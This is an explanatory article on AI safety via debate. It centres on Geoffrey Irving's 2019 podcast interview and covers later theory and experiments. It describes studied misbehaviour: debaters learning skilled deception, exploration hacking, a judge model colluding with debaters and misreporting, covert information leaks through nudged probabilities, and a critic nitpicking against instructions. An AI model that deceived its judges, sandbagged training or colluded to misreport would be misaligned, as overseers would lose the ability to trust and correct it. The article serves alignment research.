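# Geoffrey Irving's 2019 interview on AI alignment through debate

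## The interview and the debate game it explains

In AI safety, debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue about a question, a person who knows less than either of them picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. Proponents hope that telling the truth will be the surest way to win.

Geoffrey Irving developed the idea of AI alignment through debate at OpenAI with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and explained it in the podcast episode *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*. Lucas Perry interviewed him for the AI Alignment Podcast, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published the episode on 6 March 2019. Irving was then on OpenAI's safety team. He has a computer science PhD from Stanford, had worked on theorem proving with neural networks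 at Google Brain, and has screen credits on *Wall-E* and *Up*.

OpenAI's broad plan at the time was reward learning, which meant building a model of what people want by asking them, then training systems to do well according to that model. Irving divides the work into the machine learning (how to learn from few answers of uneven quality), the human side (how people respond to questions, and how best to ask), and what he calls scalability, now more often called scalable oversight. Scalability is the problem of supervising a system stronger than the people answering the questions. If those people cannot tell a good answer from one that merely looks good, they will reward the system for answers that merely look good.

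Irving's standard is what people would want if they understood all the consequences. This is close to what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, the judgment a person would reach after considering every relevant fact and argument. Nobody can think for that long, so he wants a procedure that approximates the result and also works as a training algorithm. He aims for the standard but doesn't expect to reach it.

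### The rules and the claim they rest on

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the simplest version of the game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
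5. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is exactly the other's loss), and each debater tries only to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge is told to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. Unlike in a school debate, nobody assigns the debaters a side, so both may argue for the same answer. A debater also doesn't have to reply to everything, because refuting one of the opponent's arguments is enough. This keeps the game short.

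Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and his co-authors call this an empirical matter, and it may hold for some kinds of question and judge but not others. Training encourages honesty where the claim holds, because a lying debater should expect to be exposed and lose, but it encourages skilled deception where the claim fails.

Irving begins his case for the claim with an example from gymnastics. He is bad at it, but he can recognise a graceful flip, so he can judge one without a debate. Other answers look fine but contain a hidden flaw. A judge who would never have found the flaw alone may understand it at once when an opponent points it out. Sometimes the objection is itself misleading, and the judge can see this only after hearing a reply.

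The 2018 paper gives an example about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped before that reply would have chosen Alaska, even though the matter may have seemed settled. The debate should continue until one debater sees that it can't change the judge's mind and resigns. Alice can't win by switching to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. In theory, each added round lets the same judge settle a wider range of questions.

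### Training the debaters, and using them

Debate requires training both the debaters and a model that stands in for the human judge. The stand-in reads a transcript and predicts whom a person would declare the winner, because people don't have time to read every debate that training requires. Irving and colleagues expect the stand-in to need less data than the debaters, since judging should be easier than debating. They would test it by showing the same debates to it and to a person.

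The debaters then improve through self-play, playing against copies of themselves with the predicted verdict as their reward. One language model can fill both roles, with its reward flipping when it switches from writing the answer to writing the counterargument. In March 2019 OpenAI was still at the first step, with a single model answering questions and a person judging the answers. Irving argues that if truth wins and training finds the winning strategy, the trained system will tell the truth, though he told Perry that "those are large assumptions."

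Perry asked how honesty learned inside the game would carry over once the debaters were taken out of it. Irving answered that they stay in the game, and each question put to them starts a new one. The option that takes the least computing time is to stop after the first move, which is already an answer, and trust it, because a debater that can predict the objections should open with an answer that survives them. With more computing time, the debaters can play perhaps 1,000 games on the same question with a model as the judge, much as a Go program plays out many games from one position before it picks a move. Irving is most interested in having the person who asked the question judge some of the debates, so that they learn the reasons as well as the answer.

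The method that needs fewer resources also works with no person present. If a program repeatedly queries it for the next action and carries out the answer, the result is an autonomous agent. Irving did not want to begin with agents, and preferred to keep such systems for slow, deliberate questions where there is time for a minute of internal argument.

Holding a debate for every action or word would be impractical for large outputs, so Irving proposes debating the whole output at once. In his example, each debater writes a book on metaethics, say 300 pages long, and the two then debate which book is better. If one debater has buried a subtle, malicious argument in the middle, the other only has to point to that passage. The judge reads about a page instead of 600, and since any bad passage can lose the game, the best opening move is to write the best book. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An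 Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), applies the same reasoning to a legal contract of several thousand pages, where a second AI has to find a flaw in only a few lines.

Debate works best when a short passage is enough to show the fault. A book can also mislead through its emphasis, even if every sentence is true. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, including Irving, discuss a version of this problem in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out the argument a company would need to make that a research system trained through debate is safe. They concede that debating whether a paper contains untrue claims might miss claims that are true but misleading, as well as errors that are harmless individually but harmful together. They think debating the steps the system took to produce the paper would help somewhat, but other methods may be necessary.

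### From amplification and AlphaGo to a zero-sum game

Irving arrived at the idea of debate through amplification, Christiano's proposal for answering hard questions. Amplification splits a question repeatedly into easier ones until a person can check the pieces, then combines them into an answer. In the standard version, a person does the splitting. Irving worried that such an elaborate process would waste effort, and that a safe method would lose out to unsafe ones if it were much less efficient.

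He had also been considering training a chain of explainers. If people couldn't understand an answer, one module would explain it, and if they couldn't understand the explanation, another would explain that. He could see no end to this, and it felt to him like "ridiculous epicycles". Then DeepMind built AlphaGo, a Go program that searched through possible continuations during training as well as in play, and learned from the improved moves the search found. Irving saw that if the first explainer looks for flaws in the answer, and the second looks for flaws in those flaws, the endless chain becomes a two-player zero-sum game, a kind of game machine learning was already very good at.

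Theory also supports the preference. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. If a game has two players with exactly opposed interests and is small enough to write out as a table of every strategy and payoff, finding an equilibrium is a convex problem, which is like finding the lowest point in a landscape with a single valley by walking downhill. This takes polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size.

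If there is a third player, or if the two players' interests partly overlap, the problem becomes PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution certainly exists, but finding it can amount to following a trail of steps that may be exponentially long. "Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in the class, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them, which few computer scientists expect to find.

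It is less clear how relevant this theorem is to debate. Irving limits it to small games, and no table could hold all possible debates. He takes the theorem as a hint about where good algorithms will keep appearing, and results up to 2019 fit that reading. Programs did very well at Go and the video game Dota, while poker, with its hidden cards, and games with many players needed more complicated methods that worked less well. But he also limits that good record to games without too many possible moves per turn, and a debater can say almost anything on its turn.

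Irving and colleagues also have a non-algorithmic reason for keeping the game zero-sum. They reject the safer-sounding option of rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, because nobody has a definition of honesty to score against, and debaters with a shared reward could settle on lies that agree with each other.

### What a debater is thinking

Irving sees a gap in the proposal because a debater's reasoning is hidden, unlike the position on a Go board. Training rewards a debater for winning, and a system that learns a great deal about the world in order to win may develop goals of its own. He would like to know why a debater says something as well as what it says.

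His remedy is to bring motives into the debate. Bob could argue that Alice made a statement only because of some malicious thought. This charge is currently worthless because anybody can make it without evidence that others can check. Irving points out to Perry that he could accuse Perry of malicious thoughts in the same way. With good interpretability tools, which read a model's internal workings, Bob could show the judge the thought itself. But an advanced system's thoughts will probably be advanced too, so describing them to a person may itself require something like debate. Irving said in 2019 that nobody had built a system combining debate with such tools.

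The 2018 paper contains a cruder form of the idea, in which each debater sees the other's internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes as it works) from earlier turns. This should make a deliberate lie trivial for the opponent to discover, "if not to refute", since the opponent still has to convince the judge. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes the fuller version as a separate proposal, in which debaters inspect each other's internals and win by presenting evidence of problematic thinking.

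Recent training experiments have not used such tools. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Google Gemini model to play both the solver of a mathematics problem and a critic of the solution, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Each player's reasoning was hidden from its opponent and the judge. In one test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Early in training it obeyed, and sometimes revealed this by writing that it was supposed to be wrong. Further training raised its accuracy to about that of a normally instructed solver.

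That is encouraging, but the reward for winning also overrode good instructions. When the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, the reward led it to nitpick anyway. Both results involve goals given in a prompt, which leaves open what happens when a system has acquired a goal through training. Kenton and colleagues call their test relatively mild and leave learned misbehaviour to future work.

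Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even if honesty wins, a debater can use an honest victory for another purpose. In their example, a debater correctly proves that a bridge is unsafe, but picks evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody had asked about. The paper's proof concerns a formal game in which one debater reports a probability for each step of a long computation and the opponent may challenge any report. Nudging every report slightly in one direction barely affects who wins, but the information leaked about the side issue grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds, until nothing is left to leak.

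Their partial repair lets the opponent challenge a drift that persists over many rounds. With this check, a debater who drifts far enough to be caught wins at most one time in 150, while one who reports honestly on a true claim still wins at least three times in five. The repair gives the judge more to check and still misses smaller drifts.

Buhl and colleagues worry about a motive that acts earlier, during training. A debater might avoid trying certain strong arguments so that training never reinforces them, a failure known as exploration hacking. They ask for evidence that the debater is not passing up large rewards, rather than a direct reading of its motives, and that is at least a better-defined target. Nobody yet knows how to supply that evidence. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect it to require new techniques that look inside the model, so some form of what Irving wished for in 2019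 is still wanted.

### Who aligns the judge?

The other gap concerns the stand-in judge, because debate assumes that judging is easier than debating. If a model needs human-level ability to judge well, someone has to build and align a human-level judge before training the first debater, which is the problem debate was meant to solve. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving called this unresolved and thought it also threatened some other scalability methods. He hoped that a judge needs only to check whether one statement is consistent with the next, which is easier than producing a long chain of reasoning.

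Work from 2026 suggests that debate helps only judges with a minimum level of ability. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debate with consultancy, where a single adviser talks to the judge unopposed, and found that debate did better only when the judge was above a certain capability threshold. Their successful pairings include Claude Opus 4.6 debating before Opus 4.5, so a judge above the threshold can still be a very capable model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker language models had no comparable gain in most settings and sometimes got worse. This is a difficulty for a scheme in which models do most of the judging.

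Debate can make up for some weakness in the judge. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and keeping its responses under fifty words, its verdicts worsened faster as training went on. Giving the solver a rebuttal brought the solver's accuracy nearly back to its level under the stronger judge.

These results concern competence, but Irving also worried about trust. Buhl and colleagues address the risk that a model simulating human judgment might deliberately misreport it, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. They suggest using tests to show that the judge is incapable of this, but admit that this may not work for sufficiently capable judges. The capability floor makes this harder to show, because the judge must be capable enough to follow the debate but not capable enough to rig it.

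## What a short debate can settle: counting primes, the black swan and average height

In theory, a judge who can check only simple steps can still settle questions that nobody could work out in a lifetime. Irving explained this idea to Perry in the Future of Life Institute interview, and the 2018 paper contains the theorem behind it. In the paper, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that accepts or rejects a transcript in polynomial time, and they give the debaters unlimited computing power. Each added turn then lets the debate settle questions in a higher complexity class. Complexity classes group yes-or-no questions by the time or memory needed to answer them.

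| Turns | The answer to q is yes if | Class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | two-round games |
| n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE | games of variable length |

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". At the lowest level, H answers the question q unaided. In NP, Alice supplies an x that H might never have found but can check, like a completed sudoku. In Σ₂P, she needs an x that survives every objection y Bob could raise. PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. An example is perfect play at Go with a limit on the number of turns.

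By the theorem, any problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which perfect play, over polynomially many turns, gives the right answer. The proof uses the textbook result that any such problem can be written in the form of the table's last row, a chain of "there is" and "for every" that ends in a polynomial-time check. Alice chooses the value at each "there is", Bob chooses at each "for every", and H judges the result. If the true answer is yes, Alice has a winning choice at each of her turns, whatever Bob does, and if it is no, Bob has one at each of his.

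Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only". They don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE, and a person reading a transcript is less reliable than H. The theorem gives them hope that a weak judge need not limit how capable an honest system can become.

### Counting the primes below 16

One of their illustrations is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must then say how many are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to seven. Bob picks a half where her number is wrong, she splits that half in the same way, and they continue.

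| Range in dispute | True number of primes | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 to 15 | 2 | 3 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 |

After four picks, Alice has to call 15 prime. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but whenever the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. If she had said six, Bob would have had no wrong count to pick.

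Doubling the range adds only one pick. A debate over the number of primes below 2³⁰⁰ takes 300 picks, while the fastest counting method Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2¹⁵⁰ steps. The judge still only adds a few numbers and tests one for primality. Bob, however, has to know at every pick which half's count is false, and the theorem assumes that he does.

The same halving can check a long simulation. Alice states how it ends and where it stood halfway, and Bob disputes one half. They repeat this on the disputed half until the judge has only a single step to check. The method fails if the simulation involves chance, because Alice can choose random events that each look plausible but together produce a very improbable outcome, just as each toss in a run of a thousand heads looks normal on its own. The 2018 paper left that problem open.

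### One path for a whole tree

The full case for an answer is a tree of all the arguments, the replies to them and the replies to those replies. A debate follows one path through this tree, and Irving trusts that path because an opponent chose it. At each turn, Bob attacks the part of Alice's case he thinks is most likely to be false. Irving argues that if strong debaters never reach a false statement this way, the whole tree is true. Long arguments are usually long because they branch, so a debate can be much shorter than the argument it tests.

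Amplification also has a tree, but a person splits each question, and Irving guesses that they break it into between two and ten easier ones. A few levels of such a tree contain relatively few questions. A debater can answer with any sentence, so even a two-turn debate covers an enormous number of possible objections. If the judge can compare two vacation destinations, two turns are enough to find the best one. Alice names a place, and Bob wins if he can name a better one. Amplification has to work through the candidates, and halving a list of 1,000 destinations until single places remain takes ten levels.

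By Irving's account, Christiano and the researcher Andreas Stuhlmüller lean towards having amplification start with a question about method, such as how to decide where to go on vacation. Irving would rather stay with the choice between Bali and Alaska, because he expects people to judge better when the reasoning is simple. But Irving and colleagues note that this advantage disappears if amplification also trains its question-splitter as an opponent, to expose errors in the answers.

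Irving gave the counterexample himself. Suppose there is exactly one black swan in the world, and Alice claims there are none. Bob could refute her in a single statement by pointing to the swan, and the judge could easily check it. But if Bob is too weak to find the swan, the false claim stands. A short debate is powerful because Bob can choose from a huge number of possible replies, but he has to search through them to find the right one.

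### Average height and tomorrow's weather

Some questions, such as the average height of a person, are awkward even for strong debaters. Alice gives an average for everyone and for each half of the world's population, Bob disputes one half, and they repeat this with the disputed half until one person is left to measure. For 8 billion people this takes about 33 halvings. The debaters also need to know the average for every group along the way and describe each group in terms the judge can understand.

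Irving's shortcut is to use chance. Alice claims a number, someone draws a person at random, and her penalty is the square of the difference between her claim and that person's height. This takes two steps. Suppose the population is three people, who are 150, 160 and 170 cm tall:

| Alice's claim (cm) | Penalty for each possible draw | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0, 100, 400 | 166.7 |
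| 155 | 25, 25, 225 | 91.7 |
| 160 | 100, 0, 100 | 66.7 |
| 165 | 225, 25, 25 | 91.7 |
| 170 | 400, 100, 0 | 166.7 |

The average penalty is the variance of the heights (here 66.7) plus the square of the distance between the claim and the true mean, so Alice minimizes it by claiming the true mean. A wrong claim can still do better on a single draw, since 170 scores perfectly if the tallest person is drawn. Honesty is therefore Alice's best strategy only on average, and only if she can't influence the draw.

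Irving said it would be "super embarrassing" if elaborate alignment schemes could not answer trivial statistical questions quickly, but he thought this problem was more or less solved. He was less sure about forecasts based on intuition about the data. A model trained on years of weather records may correctly predict rain tomorrow but be unable to support the prediction with anything beyond that intuition. There is no mean to compute and no step for Bob to dispute. Irving worried that debate might not compete with other methods if it could not use this kind of pattern matching.

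Irving had ideas in 2019 but no solution, and the problem was still open in 2025. Buhl and colleagues think it is especially likely to arise in AI research, where a researcher's taste is hard to defend step by step. They add that making such knowledge explicit might require very large trees of arguments.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob fails to find the black swan because he is weak. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a harder case, the obfuscated argument, in which Alice can make an argument with a flaw that neither debater can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains it using a number that is hard to factor.

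Let x be the product of two secret primes, each several hundred digits long. Both debaters know from the Miller–Rabin test, which is fast, that x is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the square root of x, into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of her ten statements is false, but he would have to factor x to say which, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. If he guesses a range, Alice divides it again, and Bob loses even though both of them know he is right.

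The PSPACE theorem still holds, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can factor any number. Trained systems don't have that ability, and people in Barnes's debate experiments ran into obfuscated arguments that no one had planned. In most later theoretical work, researchers have looked for rules under which an honest debater with ordinary limits can still win.

### Writing the argument out in full

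*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) does not use the halving. Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. If the computation takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. However, people must be able to check the whole argument if they had the time. This rules out a case like the count of primes below 2³⁰⁰, because nobody could list the numbers.

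The protocol also allows for judges who disagree. In one example, the debaters review studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice excludes a study and says three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. When a step depends on chance, each debater contributes a random number and the protocol combines them, so neither can rig the result as Alice rigged the simulation.

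This version assumes that small errors in such shares can't add up to a large error in the final answer. A constant, K, measures how far they can add up, and the number of human judgments grows with K². That number does not depend on the length of the argument, but with the constants in the published protocol, one disputed judgment needs millions of ratings even when K is 1. The theorem is much more useful for showing how the number of judgments grows than for estimating how many a debate would need in practice.

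*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge must read. Again one debater, Alice, writes out the whole check, recording the result of each elementary operation. Bob then gives the address of one result that he says is wrong, and the judge reads the address, the recorded result and its two inputs. For m operations this comes to log₂ m + 3 bits, which is 23 for a million operations and 43 for a trillion. For any question that debate can settle under the PSPACE theorem, the number of bits the judge needs to read is only proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it offers no protection against obfuscated arguments. A human judge would also need enough context to understand what a single step means.

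The 2023 protocol tolerates some disagreement. The judge rejects a reported probability only if it misses by a set margin, about a sixth of a percentage point when K is 1. A debater can report anything inside the margin and still win, which allows the leak that Holland and colleagues describe. They find that the leak grows with the square of the size of each nudge.

### Putting probabilities on the pieces

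Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, returns to splitting questions and gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, puts a probability on each one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and she gains only if she is right. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and so on, until a person judges the last one.

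In the example of Alice's ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one of her statements is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. He is then certain that x is not prime without knowing where the factor is. Alice doesn't know either, so whichever statement she picks is probably true. That leaves Bob wrong by only ten percentage points, and her reward is small. If she hides the flaw again one level down, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice therefore loses a debate she used to win when nobody could find the flaw.

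Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice wins if she can answer all her subclaims and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims change the conclusion only slightly. They also prove that a dishonest Alice loses on average to a Bob with similar computing power, whether or not her argument is stable. The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments, including ordinary mathematical proofs, in which one wrong step invalidates the whole proof. The authors suggest using computer-checked proofs for those.

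Bob's work is "comparable" only in a loose sense, because the bound on it includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Constructing him requires the true answers at every step, so nobody could run the construction, and training would have to find him some other way. The 2025 version also had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected the error.

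*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stability requirement and gets a stronger guarantee from simpler rules. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really support it, so she has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't have to know which ones, because picking one of the 66 at random gives him a better than one in four chance of finding a false report. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false report could overturn it, and Bob's chance of finding that report might be just one in 50. In that case, the rules let Bob win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive.

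This guarantee holds for each question individually, whereas the 2025 protocol's held on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But the debate must be repeated many times, because with a one in four chance at each of five levels, Bob may catch a lie in only one debate out of 1,024. That still takes far fewer statements than checking 99 branches at every level, which would require about 9.5 billion.

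Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that it can query but not inspect, as all earlier theory on debate does. They also describe a 2026 result by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi. It shows that a single AI can prove its answer to the judge, without a second debater, if the answer would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgments were wrong.

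### What a safety case would need

The safety case sketch that Irving co-wrote in 2025 uses prover-estimator debate to argue for one particular system, an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues set out four claims that the company would have to defend:

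1. Training has brought the debaters close to the game's equilibrium, which requires ruling out exploration hacking.
2. Near that equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases. The protocol must defeat obfuscated arguments, the questions must be stable, and the human judgments must be free of large systematic errors.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because the company keeps training the system on debates about its actual work.
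4. The setting can tolerate that many errors, so that a few bad actions can't add up to a disaster.

For the second claim, they compare debate with an imaginary process in which judges see every branch of the tree. Even that process could go wrong if Alice used a term in different senses in different branches, because a judge who sees only the end of one branch would miss the switch. Cross-examination, which puts questions to separate copies of a debater, can expose this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

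Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines. If a question is unstable, they expect the system to return no answer, which is safe but unhelpful. They don't know how to show that the questions a company would ask are mostly stable, and they leave the box for that evidence blank in their diagram of the argument.

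## Two early tests: digits from a few pixels and a debate between experts

The proofs assume a judge who gets small steps right. Only experiments can show whether an honest debater beats a liar in front of a real judge, and Irving had few to report when he spoke to Perry in March 2019. OpenAI had run one machine learning experiment, in which the debaters argued by showing pixels, and a few informal debates between people.

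### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The pixel experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a judge, a small neural network, to identify a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels of its strokes. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. They did not train it further during the debates.

Both debaters see the whole image, but the judge sees only the pixels they reveal. The honest debater argues for the true digit, say a 7, and the liar must name a false one, say an 8, before play starts. They take turns revealing one stroke pixel at a time, three each in the six-pixel game. The judge then scores the two named digits on the revealed pixels, and the debater whose digit scores higher wins. An image counts as a loss for the honest debater if any of the nine possible lies succeeds.

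| Pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar free to change its digit | Debate, liar names its digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Requiring debaters to name their digit first helps the honest one a lot. Without this rule, the liar wins if the judge settles on any wrong digit, so the honest debater has to rule out nine digits with two or three pixels. If the liar has already named 8, those pixels only have to rule out an 8. Irving and colleagues see this as a small example of why short debates can work, since a claim fixed in advance leaves less to refute. The rule also reduces the advantage of moving second. In the four-pixel game, the honest debater won 51.0% of the time when moving first and 68.4% when moving second without the rule, compared with 83.8% and 86.7% with it.

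Irving told Perry that "you train debaters" for this game, but the paper describes no such training. The debaters chose each move by tree search, trying 10,000 continuations and scoring them with the judge. The experiment shows that honesty usually wins this game when both sides play very well. It doesn't test whether training would make a debater honest, which was one of the "large assumptions" Irving admitted to.

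In most of the successful lies, the debater claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was especially easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9, probably because the game allows debaters to show only stroke pixels. An honest debater therefore can't disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

The liar can pick misleading pixels but can't make up false ones, whereas a debater using language can make up anything. The judge isn't a person, so the result doesn't show how human patience or prejudice would affect a debate. The debaters have an advantage over the judge because they see more, not because they reason better. Irving and colleagues deliberately substituted extra information for better reasoning, because in 2018 there were few tasks on which an AI system was more capable than people. Many later experiments do the same.

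### A cat, a dog and one pixel

To test debate with human judges and ordinary language, OpenAI built a website where two people argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. They can say anything and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each may reveal one pixel per game.

In the 2018 paper's example, the honest debater says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar can't admit that, so he says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest debater replies that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie has to fit the surrounding details, and the dispute narrows until a single pixel can settle it. Often nobody needs to reveal that pixel, because if Alice says it is green and Bob doesn't use his pixel to prove her wrong, he has conceded the point.

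The honest player usually won these informal games. But *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which Irving wrote with Amanda Askell, gives a reason to distrust the result. A judge can ask each player to name as many details of the picture as possible in 15 seconds. The honest player only has to describe what they see, while a human liar struggles to invent details that quickly. An AI liar might not struggle, so such a win may reveal nothing about debate between AI systems.

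### Two debates about computer science

Irving and Askell also describe informal debates at OpenAI between people who knew theoretical computer science, with a layperson as judge. The debaters agreed on the true answer, but one had to argue for a false one.

One debate asked whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time without randomness, while BPP also allows random numbers and a small risk of error. The judge in the room said little, because the debaters wanted a finished transcript to show to other laypeople. Irving, the honest debater, told Perry that the judge misunderstood his early explanation of the question. Irving didn't notice, so he appeared to be defending a harder position than he was, and the judge believed the dishonest debater.

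For a later debate, they let the judge ask questions throughout. The debate was about how fast a quantum computer can solve boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any inputs to a logical circuit make its output true. Irving described a similar question to Perry, whether quantum computers can solve every problem in NP. The two are close because a fast method for satisfiability would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, though not from a page about the question itself. Anything else the debaters said could be a lie, and the debate had a limit of 3,000 words.

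Red, the liar, said that a quantum computer could solve a circuit with N inputs in about N² steps using Shor's algorithm. Shor's algorithm is real, but it factors numbers rather than solving circuits. Blue said that nobody had proved how long the problem takes, but that the time probably grows exponentially, as 2^(cN), with c between 0.1 and 0.5. For 100 inputs, Red's figure is about 10,000 steps, while the top of Blue's range is about a million billion.

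The judge chose to examine Red's algorithm. It would start with every input at zero, let the inputs drift at random, and constantly check that they were either all zero or a solution. In quantum mechanics, frequent checking can stop a system from moving into a different state. Red claimed the checks would keep the computer out of every wrong setting while it drifted from zero to the solution. Blue agreed the effect was real, but said it would also hold the computer at zero whenever the solution was far away.

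The judge also doubted Red's method, but Red replied that everyday intuitions fail in quantum physics. Blue then admitted not having done the calculation. At this point Blue was sure the algorithm failed but could not say exactly where, much as with an obfuscated argument.

Blue made progress by asking for details. Each state of a quantum computer has an amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the probability of finding the computer in that state. Red said the solution's amplitude grew by a constant factor at every step. Blue asked for the exact matrix that did this, and Red said it was too large to write out. Red eventually gave a rule instead, in which each step moves a little amplitude from the all-zero state to the solution, in proportion to the amplitude the solution already has.

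Blue then used the Wikipedia sentence that the probabilities in a quantum system must always add up to one. Red's rule breaks this law. Suppose the solution has amplitude 0.6 and the all-zero state has 0.8, so the probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64. Moving 0.06, a tenth of the solution's amplitude, from the all-zero state to the solution gives 0.66 and 0.74. The amplitudes still add up to 1.4, but the probabilities add up to about 0.98. Red answered that a measurement after each step would restore the total. Blue replied that the laws of physics also have to hold before the measurement, and the debate reached its limit.

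The judge and everyone who later read the transcript correctly chose Blue, but it is unclear how much of the algebra they followed. The judge had said that a lot of the argument was "over my head". In the last calculation, Blue mistakenly adds the moved amplitude to the all-zero state, while Red's rule subtracts it. Neither Red nor the judge mentioned the error. Blue's objection is still correct, because the probabilities fail to add up to one either way. Red's reluctance to write down a matrix may have persuaded the judge and readers as much as the contradiction did.

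Irving and Askell present the transcript as an illustration rather than data. Their main lesson from these debates was that the format matters a great deal. Irving told Perry that debaters need to know what the judge is thinking, although this also helps a liar find the judge's weaknesses.

### Stories the judge cannot read

Larger experiments came a few years later. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debate team, to argue over questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters had the story. Each defended one of two answers and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop.

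Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser, who also had access to the story, answered the judge's questions and had to defend the wrong answer half the time. They intended consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback.

Human judges were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with a human consultant. Dishonest human consultants fooled them 40% of the time. When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate had no advantage: judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. In the GPT-4 consultancies, judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), so consultancy may have done well only because GPT-4's dishonest arguments were easy to spot.

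In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of story. Their debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one a model rated most persuasive.

| Who argued | Who judged | Debate | Consultancy | Judge with no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | 84% | 74% | near 50% |
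| GPT-4 (2023) | People | 78% | 80% | near 50% |
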